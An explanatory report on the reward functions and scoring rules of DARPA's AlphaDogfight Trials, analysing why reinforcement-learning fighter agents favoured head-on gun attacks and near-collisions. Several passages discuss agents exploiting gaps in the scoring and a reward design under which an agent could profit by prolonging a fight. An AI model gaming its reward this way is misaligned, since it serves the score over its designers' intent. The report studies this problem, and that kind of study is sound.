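# Reward design for AI dogfighting agents: the AlphaDogfight Trials and DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme

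## What were the AlphaDogfight Trials, and what is a reward function?

On 20 August 2020, a computer program flying a simulated F-16 fighter beat an experienced US Air Force F-16 pilot in all five of their dogfights. A dogfight is combat between fighter aircraft close enough for the pilots to see each other, and in these fights the only weapon was a gun. Heron Systems, a small company in Maryland, had built the program. The match concluded the AlphaDogfight Trials, an eight-team competition sponsored by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research agency, and organised by the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL).

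The pilot is publicly known only by his call sign, "Banger". *DARPA*, Aviation Week's article on the match, describes him as a graduate of the instructor course at the Air Force Weapons School with more than 2,000 hours in the F-16. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022), APL's own history of the competition, reports that Heron's program won with quick kills as the two aircraft first met. Banger survived the early passes only in the fifth fight, by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane of the fight, and he lost that one too. Many of the winning shots came from the front, a kind of attack that pilots are not allowed to practise on one another.

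Heron's engineers had trained the program by reinforcement learning, so it developed its tactics through a very long run of trial and error. A number called the reward, which people had defined in advance, guided that process.

### Learning from a reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning for problems where nobody can supply a list of correct answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introductory text, gives the example of a child who learns to balance on a bicycle by riding it, without any model of friction or body dynamics. Researchers call the learner the agent and everything outside it the environment. At each step, the agent receives an observation of the current situation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a new situation and a reward, a single number that rates how that step went.

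Pope, Ide and colleagues (2022), who built Lockheed Martin's entry, describe how this loop ran in the competition in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials*. Fifty times per simulated second, the agent received the altitude, speed and attitude of its own aircraft and its opponent's, along with the distance and direction to the opponent. The simulation also tracked each aircraft's health, but Lockheed's engineers did not give this information to their agent. The simulation added no sensor noise, so the agent always knew exactly where the other aircraft was. Each of the agent's actions set the throttle and the surfaces that roll, pitch and yaw the aircraft.

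The mapping from observations to actions is the policy. In the Lockheed agent it consisted of neural networks. Early in training a policy produces more or less random flying, and the learning algorithm then adjusts it, a little at a time, so that actions with good consequences become more likely. "Good" here refers to the total reward over time and not to the next reward alone. An agent may do well to give up a poor shot now if the turn that it makes instead leads to a better one. The standard expression for the total is

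r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps. The discount factor γ is a number no greater than 1, and any value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. Pope and colleagues set it at 0.99, which sounds like almost no discount. But the parts of their agent that worked the controls made fifty decisions a second, so a reward one second away counted for about 60 per cent of its face value, and a reward ten seconds away for less than 1 per cent. Designers who choose a discount factor are also choosing how far ahead the agent will learn to plan.

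The reward function is the rule that produces the agent's numerical reward at each step. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, the reward signal "defines the goal of the agent". The learning algorithm has no access to the designers' intentions beyond that number. Many researchers think a reward can capture a goal completely. Abel and Herrmann (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a university lecture, quote the "reward hypothesis" of Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field: everything that people mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) counts this hypothesis among the field's dogmas. If the hypothesis is true, every goal has some reward function that fits it. That doesn't guarantee that the function a particular team wrote, in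 a few months and with a contest to win, fits the goal of the people who will use the agent.

Dogfighting adds a practical difficulty because the most natural reward is rare. In the Trials' simulation, an agent earned a reward only while its opponent was within gun range and in a narrow cone ahead of its nose. Pope and colleagues point out that it earned nothing for flying smoothly or getting closer. An untrained agent that moves the controls at random will rarely reach that position and may never discover the reward.

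Researchers call such a reward sparse. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) explains that when only success is rewarded, all failed attempts have the same total reward, so the algorithm cannot tell a near miss from a hopeless attempt. Until a success comes, the agent "wanders aimlessly for long periods", as *Search Inspired Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts it. After a success, the algorithm still has to work out which earlier actions contributed to it, and a fight in the Trials could last 300 simulated seconds, or up to 15,000 actions.

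The usual remedy is reward shaping. Designers add small, frequent rewards for what experts regard as steps towards success, such as pointing the nose at the opponent or getting behind it. This speeds up learning and lets a team build in what pilots know. But DeMay and colleagues write that shaping tends to encourage behaviour that is "often unintended or not in the spirit of the game". It can also keep the agent from finding the best policy, because the designers have already specified part of the solution.

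The APL engineers preferred to train their own agents with a combination of two other methods, curriculum learning and self-play. In curriculum learning, the agent starts with an easy version of the task and moves to harder ones as its results improve. In self-play, it trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. APL's training system, the Coliseum, stored past agents and had the newest one fight them, choosing stronger opponents more often than weaker ones. Once the newest agent won often enough, the system saved a frozen copy of it with the others and started training the next version.

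Designers who use self-play don't have to give the agent advice on tactics, but they still have to define a win. An agent that has only fought itself has learned to win by the game's score, so it will ignore anything the score leaves out.

The organisers calculated the contest score using the same damage and win rules for every team. Each team chose its own reward function and could reward anything it thought would produce a winner.

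### The vocabulary of a dogfight

New fighter pilots learn close combat through basic fighter manoeuvres (BFM), the standard moves for one-on-one fights. The syllabus covers attack, defence and fights that begin on even terms. In an even start, the two fighters commonly fly towards each other and pass at close range, a moment called the merge. The main manoeuvring begins then, as each pilot turns to get behind the other.

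The attacker tries to reach the control zone, an area behind the opponent from which it can counter any defensive move and stay in control of the fight. Pope and colleagues describe the zone as roughly a cone extending from the opponent's tail, 20 degrees wide at 2,000 feet and 40 degrees wide at 4,000 feet. An attacker there can wait for a good shot, and the opponent, whose gun points forwards, cannot shoot back.

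The hard deck is a minimum altitude that counts as the ground. In the Trials it was 1,000 feet, and an aircraft that went below it lost the fight.

A wingman is a pilot who supports another pilot, the flight lead. The wingman watches the parts of the sky that the leader cannot see, attacks when the leader says to, and otherwise stays in a position to help. Much of the job is holding back, such as not chasing a tempting target when the leader needs cover.

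Commander's intent is a short statement of a mission's purpose and what the situation should be when it ends. Commanders give it so subordinates can still act well when the plan no longer fits. For instance, a pilot who knows that the purpose is to get a group of bombers home can work out that chasing a fleeing enemy for fifty miles is a mistake, even though no order forbade it.

### Where the Trials came from

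The Trials were preparation for a larger DARPA programme, Air Combat Evolution (ACE), which the agency announced in *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019). DARPA did not expect many dogfights in future wars, but chose the dogfight because instructors already use it as a test in which new pilots prove themselves and earn trust, and because it has a clear objective and a measurable outcome. It reasoned that if pilots came to trust a machine in a dogfight, they might trust it with other tasks.

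Trust was ACE's declared aim from the start. DARPA's *ACE* programme page describes a division of labour in which a human may settle the overall strategy, the targets and the choice of weapon, while the autonomous system handles the details of manoeuvre. The pilot becomes a mission commander who directs several uncrewed aircraft from the cockpit. Dan Javorsek, the Air Force officer who managed both ACE and the Trials, said in Popular Science's *Watch a computer clobber a human pilot* that people would be "battle managers", reading the context and the adversary's intent, while the software did the low-level tactical flying. DARPA has since flown AI agents in a real F-16 against a crewed one, as described in its *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024).

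The Trials were much smaller than ACE. DeMay and colleagues call them a risk-reduction effort, meaning an early test of whether the main programme's first step was feasible. Johns Hopkins APL's press release on the final described them as part of ACE, but when DARPA (2019) announced the teams, it said the Trials were related to the programme and not formally part of it. A team could enter the Trials without bidding for ACE, or bid for ACE without entering the Trials. DARPA hoped this would help it reach software developers who had never worked for the military.

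DARPA's *Air Combat Evolution (ACE) AlphaDogfight Trials* (2019), the notice that announced the competition, calls for software that controls a simulated Blue aircraft "such that it can defeat a simulated Red aircraft". Each fight was one against one, and Blue had no one to protect and no wider mission.

DARPA picked eight teams: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech. They ranged from a four-person firm to a large defence contractor. Pope and colleagues recall that their proposals varied from hand-written rules to pure machine learning. There was no prize money.

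APL, which organised the contest, helped DARPA write the call for proposals and judge the replies, built the simulation on JSBSim, an open-source model of how aircraft fly, and evaluated the results. It also made the practice opponents. The simplest, "Zombie", flew straight and level at a fixed speed to represent a cruise missile. "Rosie" made small, timed changes of height and speed. "BUD FSM" identified the state of the fight and responded with a scripted move, at about the level of a novice pilot. "AlphaMav0", which APL trained by self-play, represented an expert. APL gave the teams agents like these to train against before the first event.

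### From November 2019 to August 2020

Trial 1, held at APL in Laurel, Maryland, on 19–21 November 2019, was an exhibition in which the teams tried out the software and flew a simulated F-15 against weak APL opponents. By Trial 2, on 28–30 January 2020, the organisers had switched to the F-16 to align the contest with ACE (DARPA, *AlphaDogfight Trials Final Event Moved to August*, 2020). They had also strengthened the opponents, and they ranked the teams for the first time.

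The organisers had planned to hold the final in Las Vegas in the spring, for an audience of fighter pilots, but the pandemic delayed it and gave the teams several more months. APL used the time to hold an extra online event, Trial 2.5, in May 2020, where the teams' agents fought one another in a round robin. A further practice session followed in July.

APL then hosted Trial 3 online on 18–20 August. On the first day each team flew against five APL agents. On the second the teams played one another, over 20 fights a pairing, from starting positions that ranged from favourable to unfavourable. The best four went through to a knockout on the third day, again over 20 fights, but now always from neutral starts. DeMay and colleagues give these scores in kills:

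| Match on 20 August 2020 | Score |
|---|---|
| Semi-final: Lockheed Martin v. PhysicsAI | 13–2 |
| Semi-final: Heron Systems v. Aurora Flight Sciences | 17–2 |
| Final: Heron Systems v. Lockheed Martin | 16–4 |
| Heron Systems v. "Banger" | 5–0 |

They attributed Heron's success in the knockout to aggressive and very accurate gun attacks from the front. The five fights against Banger also began from neutral positions, at different altitudes. Banger wore a virtual-reality headset that showed an icon pointing towards the opponent whenever it was out of his view and flashed red when he was under fire. He flew much as he had been trained to in BFM, but this did not help him.

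Heron's agent was apparently not the only one to beat a pilot 5–0. Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed's agent, which had just lost the final, did the same against a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, partly with aggressive shots from head on and from the side. This is the builders' own report, though Javorsek is one of its authors, and DeMay and colleagues likewise credit the "top teams" with beating expert pilots. The two companies wrote their agents and rewards separately, yet both agents shot a human expert from the front. That makes it less likely that the tactic was a quirk of Heron's training and more likely that it had something to do with the rules they shared.

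Javorsek called the Trials a "phenomenal success" in DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). He said the goal had been to earn the respect of a fighter pilot, and eventually of fighter pilots in general, by showing that an agent could quickly learn BFM and use them in a simulated fight. The AI won 5–0, but he said it had beaten the human "in this limited environment".

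DeMay and colleagues list the three questions the Trials were set up to answer. Could anyone teach an AI algorithm to fight within visual range? Could DARPA attract a diverse set of companies, including some from outside the defence industry? And could a competition, which was an unusual programme structure, speed up the development of new AI technology?

They answer yes to each question. After four months, the leading teams' agents were flying something like basic fighter manoeuvres. By the final, most teams could attack, defend and fight from an even start, although their agents had the unrealistic advantage of perfect information about the opponent. Neither Heron, the winner, nor PhysicsAI, which finished in the top four, was a traditional defence contractor. The competition kept the teams working hard even though there was no prize.

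None of the three questions was about whether an agent would make a good wingman, which one-against-one fights could not have shown anyway. Pope and colleagues wrote that they believed their agent had the potential to be "a trustworthy co-pilot or wingman" where self-preservation comes first and nose-to-nose attacks are not feasible, but no event in the Trials tested this.

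## What did the contest score, and why did the score favour head-on gun attacks?

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper about Lockheed's agent, describes the rules that applied to every fight in the Trials. Each aircraft started with a health of 1.0. An agent won when its opponent's health reached zero, either from gun damage or from dropping below the hard deck at 1,000 feet. If both aircraft were still flying after 300 simulated seconds, the fight was a draw.

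The organisers gave each simulated aircraft a weapon engagement zone (WEZ), a narrow cone projecting from its nose. An opponent lost health for as long as it was inside the cone and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. The guns did not fire anything, so an agent only had to point the aircraft. Ben Bell, who led the development of Heron's agent, told Aviation Week that this spared his team from teaching the agent when to fire, for which the data are "really sparse".

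How fast the opponent lost health depended on the distance d, in feet, between the two aircraft:

damage per second = (3000 − d) / 2500, for d between 500 and 3,000

At the far end of the zone the rate is zero. It climbs steadily as the aircraft get closer, to 0.2 per second at 2,500 feet, 0.6 at 1,500 and 1.0 at 500. Inside 500 feet it drops back to zero. Since full health is 1.0, an opponent held in the cone at 1,500 feet lasts 1.67 seconds, and one held at 500 feet lasts a second. (Lockheed's engineers multiplied health by ten while training their agent, but in the contest it was 1.0.)

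The damage formula depends only on distance. At a given distance, a second with the opponent in the gun cone does as much damage from the front as from behind, although pilots spend years learning to get behind an opponent.

The hard deck decided many early fights. Bell said that Heron's agents went below it in almost half of their defensive situations in the earlier trials, and that the company focused on eliminating this for Trial 3. Even on the last day, one of the four finalists crashed three times, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*.

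### Two degrees or one

Accounts of the contest differ on the width of the cone. Pope and colleagues give an "aperture" of 2 degrees, while Aviation Week describes a 1-degree cone and Bell also talked about one degree.

The 2-degree and 1-degree figures almost certainly refer to the same cone. An aperture is the full angle from one edge to the other, so a cone with a 2-degree aperture extends 1 degree either side of the nose. Lockheed's engineers modelled a training reward on the damage rule, and it switched on once the nose was within 1 degree of the opponent. Bell's remark in Sandboxx News' *AI Wins Flawless Victory Against Human Fighter Pilot in DARPA Dogfight* also fits, since he said Lockheed's agent lost out when its nose was "off by that one degree". *TempFuser* (2023), a later paper on dogfighting agents, reuses the zone and also gives it as a two-degree cone between 500 and 3,000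 feet.

The edge of the cone is one degree from its centre line, which is about 52 feet at a range of 3,000 feet and less than 9 feet at 500 feet. The agent therefore scored the most where the cone was narrowest, and a small aiming error there lost it the most damage.

### One head-on pass

Suppose two fighters fly straight at each other and one keeps its nose exactly on the other all the way in. The figures below for the damage it does are this report's own calculations from the published formula, not Lockheed's or the organisers'. They assume a constant closing speed of c feet per second. Closing speed is the rate at which the gap shrinks, which in a head-on approach is the sum of the two aircraft's speeds.

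The shooter starts to do damage at 3,000 feet and stops at 500, so the pass covers 2,500 feet and lasts 2500/c seconds. During that time the damage rate rises in a straight line from 0 to 1.0 per second, which makes the average 0.5. The total is then

damage from one pass = 0.5 × 2500/c = 1250/c

| Closing speed (feet per second) | Time in the zone (seconds) | Damage from a perfect pass |
|---|---|---|
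| 1,000 | 2.5 | 1.25 (opponent destroyed after 2.2 seconds) |
| 1,250 | 2.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,500 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 1,750 | 1.43 | 0.71 |

Two aircraft flying head-on at about 440 knots each close at 1,500 feet per second, and at about 370 knots each they close at 1,250. At the lower speed, a single perfect pass destroys an undamaged opponent in two seconds. Half of the damage comes in the last 730 feet, which takes about half a second at 1,500 feet per second.

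In The War Zone's *Navy F/A-18 Squadron Commander’s Take On AI Repeatedly Beating Real Pilot*, a US Navy fighter squadron commander estimates that a neutral head-on merge leaves around three seconds for a gun shot. If he meant the contest's gun range of 2,500 feet, the closing speed would be about 830 feet per second, and a perfect pass would do one and a half times the damage needed. He may have assumed a longer range, so the 1.67 seconds in the table is the more cautious figure.

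Real passes did much less damage than a perfect one would have. The commander counted 15 valid uses of the gun by Heron's agent over its five fights with Banger, and none by Banger. If gunfire did all the damage, each shot took away an average of 0.33 of an aircraft's health. A perfect pass at 1,500 feet per second would have done two and a half times as much. The comparison is rough because he does not say whether he counted one shot per pass, but it suggests that a typical fight took about three shots. Sandboxx News likewise describes Heron's agent wearing Banger down over repeated looping merges in the first four fights.

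### The time it takes to get behind

A pilot trained in BFM would rather shoot from the control zone, out of reach of the opponent's gun. At a steady 1,500 feet behind the opponent, the formula gives 0.6 damage per second, more than the head-on average of 0.5, so an agent already there has good reason to stay. It destroys the opponent in 1.67 seconds, which happens to be how long a head-on pass lasts at 1,500 feet per second.

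Getting onto an opponent's tail is slow, though. Two F-16s that have just passed each other can turn equally hard, so neither gains on the other if both fly equally well. In a level turn at 9 G and 750 feet per second, each turns at about 22 degrees a second and completes a circle in about 16 seconds. If one managed to turn 2 degrees a second faster, it would need about 90 seconds, or more than five full circles, to gain the roughly 180 degrees between an even position and its opponent's tail. The head-on pass takes less than two seconds. The 2-degree edge is only an illustration, and a mistake by the opponent could shorten the process a great deal.

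The Navy commander describes the same process from a pilot's perspective. A pilot gains a couple of degrees at each merge until he suddenly finds himself behind the other aircraft, and the best pilots think two or three merges ahead. In the contest, however, each merge also gave the opponent a chance to shoot from the front, so an agent trying to win from behind had to survive those passes first.

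Lockheed's agent could win a positional fight, but in most fights of the final against Heron it did not survive the first nose-to-nose exchange. Pope and colleagues report that when it did survive, it was able to reach a commanding attacking position.

The knockout fights began from neutral starts, so the merge offered the first real chance to score. According to the Center for Public Integrity, Heron's agent turned towards its enemy at once and flew straight at it in every scenario, not just those with neutral starts.

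The reward supplied with the organisers' simulation also favoured speed. Pope and colleagues define it as the opponent's damage averaged over the full 300 seconds, or zero if the agent itself was destroyed. An opponent destroyed early spends more of the 300 seconds at full damage, which raises the average. If all the damage lands at once, a kill after 10 seconds is worth 0.97 and a kill after 100 seconds is worth 0.67. The organisers counted the knockout matches in kills, so a slow win was worth as much as a fast one, but any team that trained on the supplied reward rewarded its agent more for faster kills.

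### Why a small edge in aim decided the fight

A head-on attack also exposes the attacker to the opponent's gun. The distance is the same for both aircraft, so the formula gives them the same damage rate whenever both noses are on target. Any difference in damage comes from how long each one keeps the other in its cone.

Suppose agent A keeps its gun on target for 95 per cent of the pass and agent B for 90 per cent. By the time A has done 1.0 of damage, B has done 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95, so A wins with roughly 5 per cent of its health left. If a and b are the winner's and loser's fractions, the winner keeps 1 − b/a of its health, whatever the closing speed, as long as the passes continue until one aircraft is destroyed. This assumes that misses are spread evenly over the pass, but in reality a miss at 600 feet loses far more damage than one at 2,500 feet. A difference in accuracy too small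 for a spectator to see is enough to turn an even exchange into a complete win for one side, and if the difference is consistent, the same side will keep winning.

Bell gave much the same explanation for beating Lockheed. He told Aviation Week that the two aircraft were often nose-on and both doing damage, but that Heron won many of the fights by gaining a lead in the fractions of a second when Lockheed's agent let Heron's slip out of its cone. He attributed the accuracy to smooth control. Heron's agent changed its control inputs about ten times a second, whereas many of its competitors seemed to change theirs fifty times a second. The slower rate meant that the agent had to know its own path for the next three seconds, which is longer than any of the passes in the table.

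Lockheed's engineers, Pope and colleagues, give a slightly different account. Their agent scored 7 per cent more shots than Heron's in the final, but from farther away on average, so each shot did less damage. Inside 800 feet it tended to break off its attack and position itself for the next exchange, while Heron's kept attacking. Under the scoring formula, a perfect pass that ends at 800 feet does 968/c damage instead of 1250/c, about 23 per cent less, even though it gives up only the last 300 feet out of 2,500. At a closing speed of 1,250 feet per second, an agent that breaks off there does 0.77 damage, while one that stays on target does 1.0 and wins.

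The two accounts are compatible, since an agent can do less damage both by drifting off target and by turning away early. The figure of 7 per cent more shots suggests that Heron's advantage did not come only from being on target more often. Both companies had reasons to favour their own version, and settling the matter would require measuring how long each agent spent in the other's cone during the fights. Either way, the exchange was close, though the final score of 16–4 does not show it. Pope and colleagues write that Heron's agent usually came out of it with very little health left, which is what the 1 − b/a calculation predicts for two well-matched agents.

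In Breaking Defense's *AI Slays Top F-16 Pilot In DARPA Dogfight Simulation* (2020), Justin Mock, one of DARPA's commentators, credited Heron's agent with "superhuman aiming ability". The Navy commander called a gun shot from the front a low-probability shot for a human, who has to judge range, lead and plane of motion at the same time while trying to avoid a collision. Pope and colleagues count four agents that beat the pilot 5–0, so an agent did not need Heron's accuracy to win.

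The rules therefore favoured a head-on attack only for the side that expected to aim better. The side with worse aim did best to avoid the exchange, as Banger did for a while in his fifth fight. But even a tiny expected advantage could be enough to justify the attack. Bell told Sandboxx News that if the agent sees "a 51% chance of scoring a kill" as it enters a neutral merge, it will take the chance.

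Head-on gun attacks were reasonable under the contest's rules. If a win counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, an agent that attacks with a 51 per cent chance of winning averages +0.02 a fight, while one that avoids every merge and draws averages 0. This choice depends on a loss counting exactly as much as a win. If losing an aircraft counted four times as much as shooting one down, the agent would need a better than 80 per cent chance of winning to justify the attack.

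### What the score left out

An agent that finished with 1 per cent of its health got the same win as one that its opponent never hit, and the simulation's built-in reward also ignored any damage to the agent short of destruction. This favoured head-on gun attacks. If the organisers had deducted the winner's damage from its score, most of Heron's wins in the final would have been worth very little, and a slow attack from behind, in which the attacker takes no damage, would have been a much better choice. The Center for Public Integrity counted 213 kills and 16 losses for Heron's agent against other agents over the event, but these figures do not show how much health it had left after each fight.

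The rules did not penalise the risk of a collision either. Pope and colleagues list only gun damage and the hard deck as ways to lose a fight. The Center for Public Integrity reports that Heron's agent would veer away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a mid-air collision, although training rules keep pilots 500 feet apart. The geometry of the zone encouraged this, because an agent had to come very close to hitting its opponent to collect the whole 0.83. An agent that stays on target down to 500 feet, at a closing speed of 1,500 feet per second, has a third of a second left before the aircraft meet. If both then pull away from each other at 9 G, they open up a gap of about 32 feet, roughly the wingspan of an F-16.

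Other designers have avoided rewarding agents for ramming. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024), which trains an agent for missile combat, gives its success reward only when a missile brings the opponent down, though this rule does not penalise collisions.

The simulation did not model ammunition, so agents could fire without limit. It reported many quantities to them, down to the positions of individual control surfaces, but no count of remaining rounds. An agent could hold its cone on an opponent at 2,900 feet, where the damage is 0.04 per second, and lose nothing by it. A pilot with a limited supply of rounds would have to decide whether so poor a shot was worth taking. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) accounts for this by making the reward for a kill depend on how much ammunition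 the agent has left.

The simulation did report fuel, but an agent gained nothing by saving it. This probably changed little in a fight of no more than five minutes. Saving fuel would matter more to an aircraft that had to fly home or fight again.

Finally, each fight involved only two aircraft. An agent could focus on a single opponent throughout because it had no second enemy to watch for and no friendly aircraft to avoid hitting. The agents in the 2025 paper, by contrast, observe both their closest friendly aircraft and their closest opponent. Javorsek told Aviation Week that ACE would go on to fights of two against one and two against two, in the hope of eventually scaling the algorithms up to operations with many aircraft.

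## What did the competing teams reward their agents for?

Lockheed Martin's engineers wrote and published several rewards of their own, although teams could have trained their agents on the contest's damage formula alone. One reward taught an agent to get behind its opponent, and another scored close-range exchanges of fire lower than the contest's rules did. Heron Systems described its reward only in interviews, as a simple one based on where the agent's nose pointed and its distance from the opponent.

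Lockheed called its agent PHANG-MAN, short for Policy Hierarchy for Adaptive Novel Generation of MANeuvers. Pope and colleagues built it in two layers. The lower layer has three policies, called Control Zone, Aggressive Shooter and Conservative Shooter, each trained separately on its own reward. In the upper layer, a fourth policy, the selector, chooses ten times a second which of the three flies the aircraft. Each of the three could fly and win a whole fight alone, whereas the lower policies in many layered systems can do only part of the job, such as reaching a waypoint. Lockheed's three policies differed in style because they had different rewards and began their practice fights from different positions.

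### Three policies and their rewards

Each policy's reward is a sum of terms, each of which encourages or discourages one kind of behaviour. In the names of the terms, "blue" is the agent, "red" is its opponent, and a "gun snap" means getting the other aircraft into the gun cone.

| Term | What it does | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Relative position | Rewards being behind the opponent with the nose on it, and penalises the reverse | Control Zone |
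| Closure | Rewards getting closer when pursuing, and penalises it when being pursued | Control Zone |
| Too close | Penalises coming too near the opponent from behind, which risks flying past it | Control Zone |
| Track angle | Penalises any angle between the agent's nose and the opponent | Both shooters |
| Gun snap (blue) | Rewards holding the opponent in a zone much like the contest's | All three |
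| Gun snap (red) | Penalises being held in the opponent's zone | All three |
| Deck | Penalises flying below a minimum altitude | All three |

The totals are then

Control Zone reward = relative position + closure + too close + gun snap (blue) + gun snap (red) + deck

shooter reward = track angle + gun snap (blue) + gun snap (red) + deck

Pope and colleagues describe the red gun snap and coming too close as penalties, but the signs in their formulas for these two terms contradict that. The description is almost certainly right, because their table of policies gives the Conservative Shooter's red gun snap a value of −3, and rewarding an agent for being shot would have produced a very poor dogfighter. The calculations below treat both terms as penalties.

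The relative position and track angle terms matter most for head-on attacks. When an agent's nose is exactly on its opponent, the relative position term is about +1 if the agent is directly behind and about −1 if the two aircraft are head-on. The track angle term is 0 in both cases, because it measures only where the agent's own nose points.

The Control Zone policy made fifty decisions a second. In a head-on pass lasting 1.67 seconds, it would therefore lose about 83 units of reward through the position term, before discounting, and it would gain about as much by spending the same time on the opponent's tail. Retired fighter pilots helped Lockheed's engineers design this reward, and their influence shows in the policy, which learned to take up a pursuit position behind the opponent and stay there, as instructors teach.

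The two shooters had no such preference, because a shot from the front or side earned them as much as one from behind at the same range, as it did in the contest. Pope and colleagues write that they encouraged the Aggressive Shooter to take shots from those angles. Its reward discouraged head-on attacks only through the penalty for being hit, since the opponent's gun also points forwards.

Designers still write aiming terms like this one. *DRG-MAPPO* (2026), a design for teams of cooperating aircraft, gives each agent a "tactical advantage" reward of

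(1 − θ/π) × exp(−d/D)

where θ is the angle between the agent's direction of flight and its nearest enemy, d is the distance to that enemy and D is the maximum engagement range. With the enemy dead ahead at half the maximum range, the reward is 0.61, whichever way the enemy is facing. A separate penalty applies when the agent detects an incoming missile. *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* takes the other approach. Its designers made the reward for a kill depend on the opponent's angle to the agent, on the grounds that facing an opponent's tail is the favourable position for a shot.

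Lockheed's two shooters differed in how their gun-snap reward terms changed with distance. The Aggressive Shooter's reward for a hit increased at closer range, as did the contest's damage rate, so it often went for the most damaging shots and left itself open to counter-attack. In defence, it worked harder to avoid close-range hits than long-range ones.

The Conservative Shooter earned a reward of 3 for a gun snap at any distance in the zone and lost 3 for suffering one. Under the contest's formula, a second of hits at 600 feet did 24 times as much damage as a second at 2,900 feet, but the Conservative Shooter's reward was the same for both. The agent learned to hold any position from which it could score, even if it scored very little, and in defence it evaded long-range shots as hard as close ones.

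The engineers also influenced the policies through the starting positions. Half of the Control Zone policy's practice fights began at random positions, attitudes and speeds, and the other half began with one aircraft in the other's gun zone. All of the shooters' fights began in the gun zone, with the agent as the attacker in half of them, so the shooters spent nearly all their practice taking and escaping shots and very little getting into position. The engineers biased a quarter of all the fights towards low altitude, presumably so that the policies would meet the hard deck often enough to learn from it.

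Lockheed's learning algorithm contributed one more reward. Soft Actor-Critic, which the engineers used for all four policies, adds a bonus for entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's choice of actions is. The quantity that it maximises is the sum over all steps of

reward + α × entropy

where the weight α sets how much variety is worth. The bonus keeps an agent trying new things when it has not yet found a good option, and lets it become more predictable where rewards are high. The algorithm adjusts α by itself during training to keep the entropy near a target.

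### The selector, and the break-off at 800 feet

Lockheed's engineers trained the selector after freezing the policies below it. Its reward resembled the contest's damage rule. Because that signal is sparse, the engineers added a term for aim, which gave the selector some feedback at every step. Most versions also had the deck penalty.

The selector learned to use different policies against different opponents. Its mix of policies against a copy of itself was quite different from its mix against "Randy", an agent that moved at random. Pope and colleagues found that the selector did at least as well as the best single policy against any one opponent, and much better than any single policy across several opponents.

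In the final against Heron, PHANG-MAN tended to break off its head-on attacks inside 800 feet, where the contest's damage rate was near its highest. The selector's reward may largely explain this. In an even exchange, each aircraft holds the other in its gun zone. Both noses are on target, so the aiming term is zero, and both aircraft are above the deck, so only the two gun-snap terms remain. The last two columns of this table are this report's own calculations from the published rewards.

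| Distance (feet) | Contest damage per second, each way | Conservative Shooter's net reward | Selector's net reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.40 | 0 | about 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0 | −2.5 |
| 800 | 0.88 | 0 | −4.9 |

The contest's figures are in different units from the others, so only the signs and trends can be compared. Under the contest's rules, an even exchange stays even at every distance because each side does as much damage as it takes. For the selector, the penalty for being hit grew faster than the reward for hitting as the range fell. The two roughly cancelled out at 2,000 feet. At 800 feet, an agent that aimed exactly as well as its opponent lost a great deal of reward, and it could stop the loss by turning out of the other aircraft's narrow cone.

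The selector could not steer the aircraft, so it could break off only by handing over to a policy that would turn away. Two of the three policies had reasons to do so. The Control Zone policy lost reward for being head-on, and the Aggressive Shooter had an especially strong incentive to avoid close-range hits. Pope and colleagues do not report which policy was flying when PHANG-MAN broke off, so this part of the explanation is a guess.

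Their own explanations do not include the gun-snap terms. The first is that they multiplied the health of both aircraft by ten during training. A perfect head-on pass at a closing speed of 1,500 feet per second does 0.83 damage. That nearly destroys an aircraft with a health of 1.0 but takes only about 8 per cent from one with a health of 10, so a training fight would have needed twelve perfect passes to finish. An agent that sat 1,500 feet behind its opponent could destroy it in about 17 seconds. In training, PHANG-MAN nearly always had another exchange to come, and getting into a good position for it was worth more than a few extra hits now. In the contest, most of its fights against Heron ended in the first exchange.

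The discount factor probably added to this bias. Lockheed used 0.99 for both the selector and the lower policies, but the selector made only ten decisions a second, so its effective horizon was about five times as long. If two fighters meet again after a full circle of about 16 seconds, a reward at the second meeting is discounted to 20 per cent of its value for the selector and to 0.03 per cent for a lower policy.

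The second explanation is that the agent had no information about its opponent's health and no reward that depended on it, so it had to treat an opponent with 5 per cent of its health left the same as an undamaged one. Pope and colleagues write that they "inadvertently trained our agent to allow giving away near victories". In the conference version of their paper, they add that they gave no reward for fully depleting the opponent's health.

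The table of rewards has no term for destroying the opponent or winning, which is surprising for an agent built to win fights. Lockheed's policies earned reward for each moment of good aim or good position, and destroying the opponent ended the fight and stopped the rewards. An agent rewarded this way has no reason to hurry, and may even collect more reward by keeping a helpless opponent alive. There is no published evidence that PHANG-MAN did this on purpose, though this is the sort of reward that would lead an agent to prefer the next exchange over the present one. *DRG-MAPPO* does include separate rewards for winning and for each kill, with matching penalties for losing and for being destroyed.

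All of these explanations may be partly right. Training one agent with normal health, and another with gun-snap terms that cancel at every distance, would help distinguish between them. Pope and colleagues list thirteen versions of PHANG-MAN and do not mention changing the health multiplier in any of them.

Lockheed's reward penalised PHANG-MAN for being hit, but the contest ignored damage to the winner. PHANG-MAN learned to avoid being hit, which put it at a disadvantage against an opponent that kept shooting. It would be a little unfair to call the penalty a mistake, because any pilot would want to avoid being hit.

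### Thirteen versions of one agent

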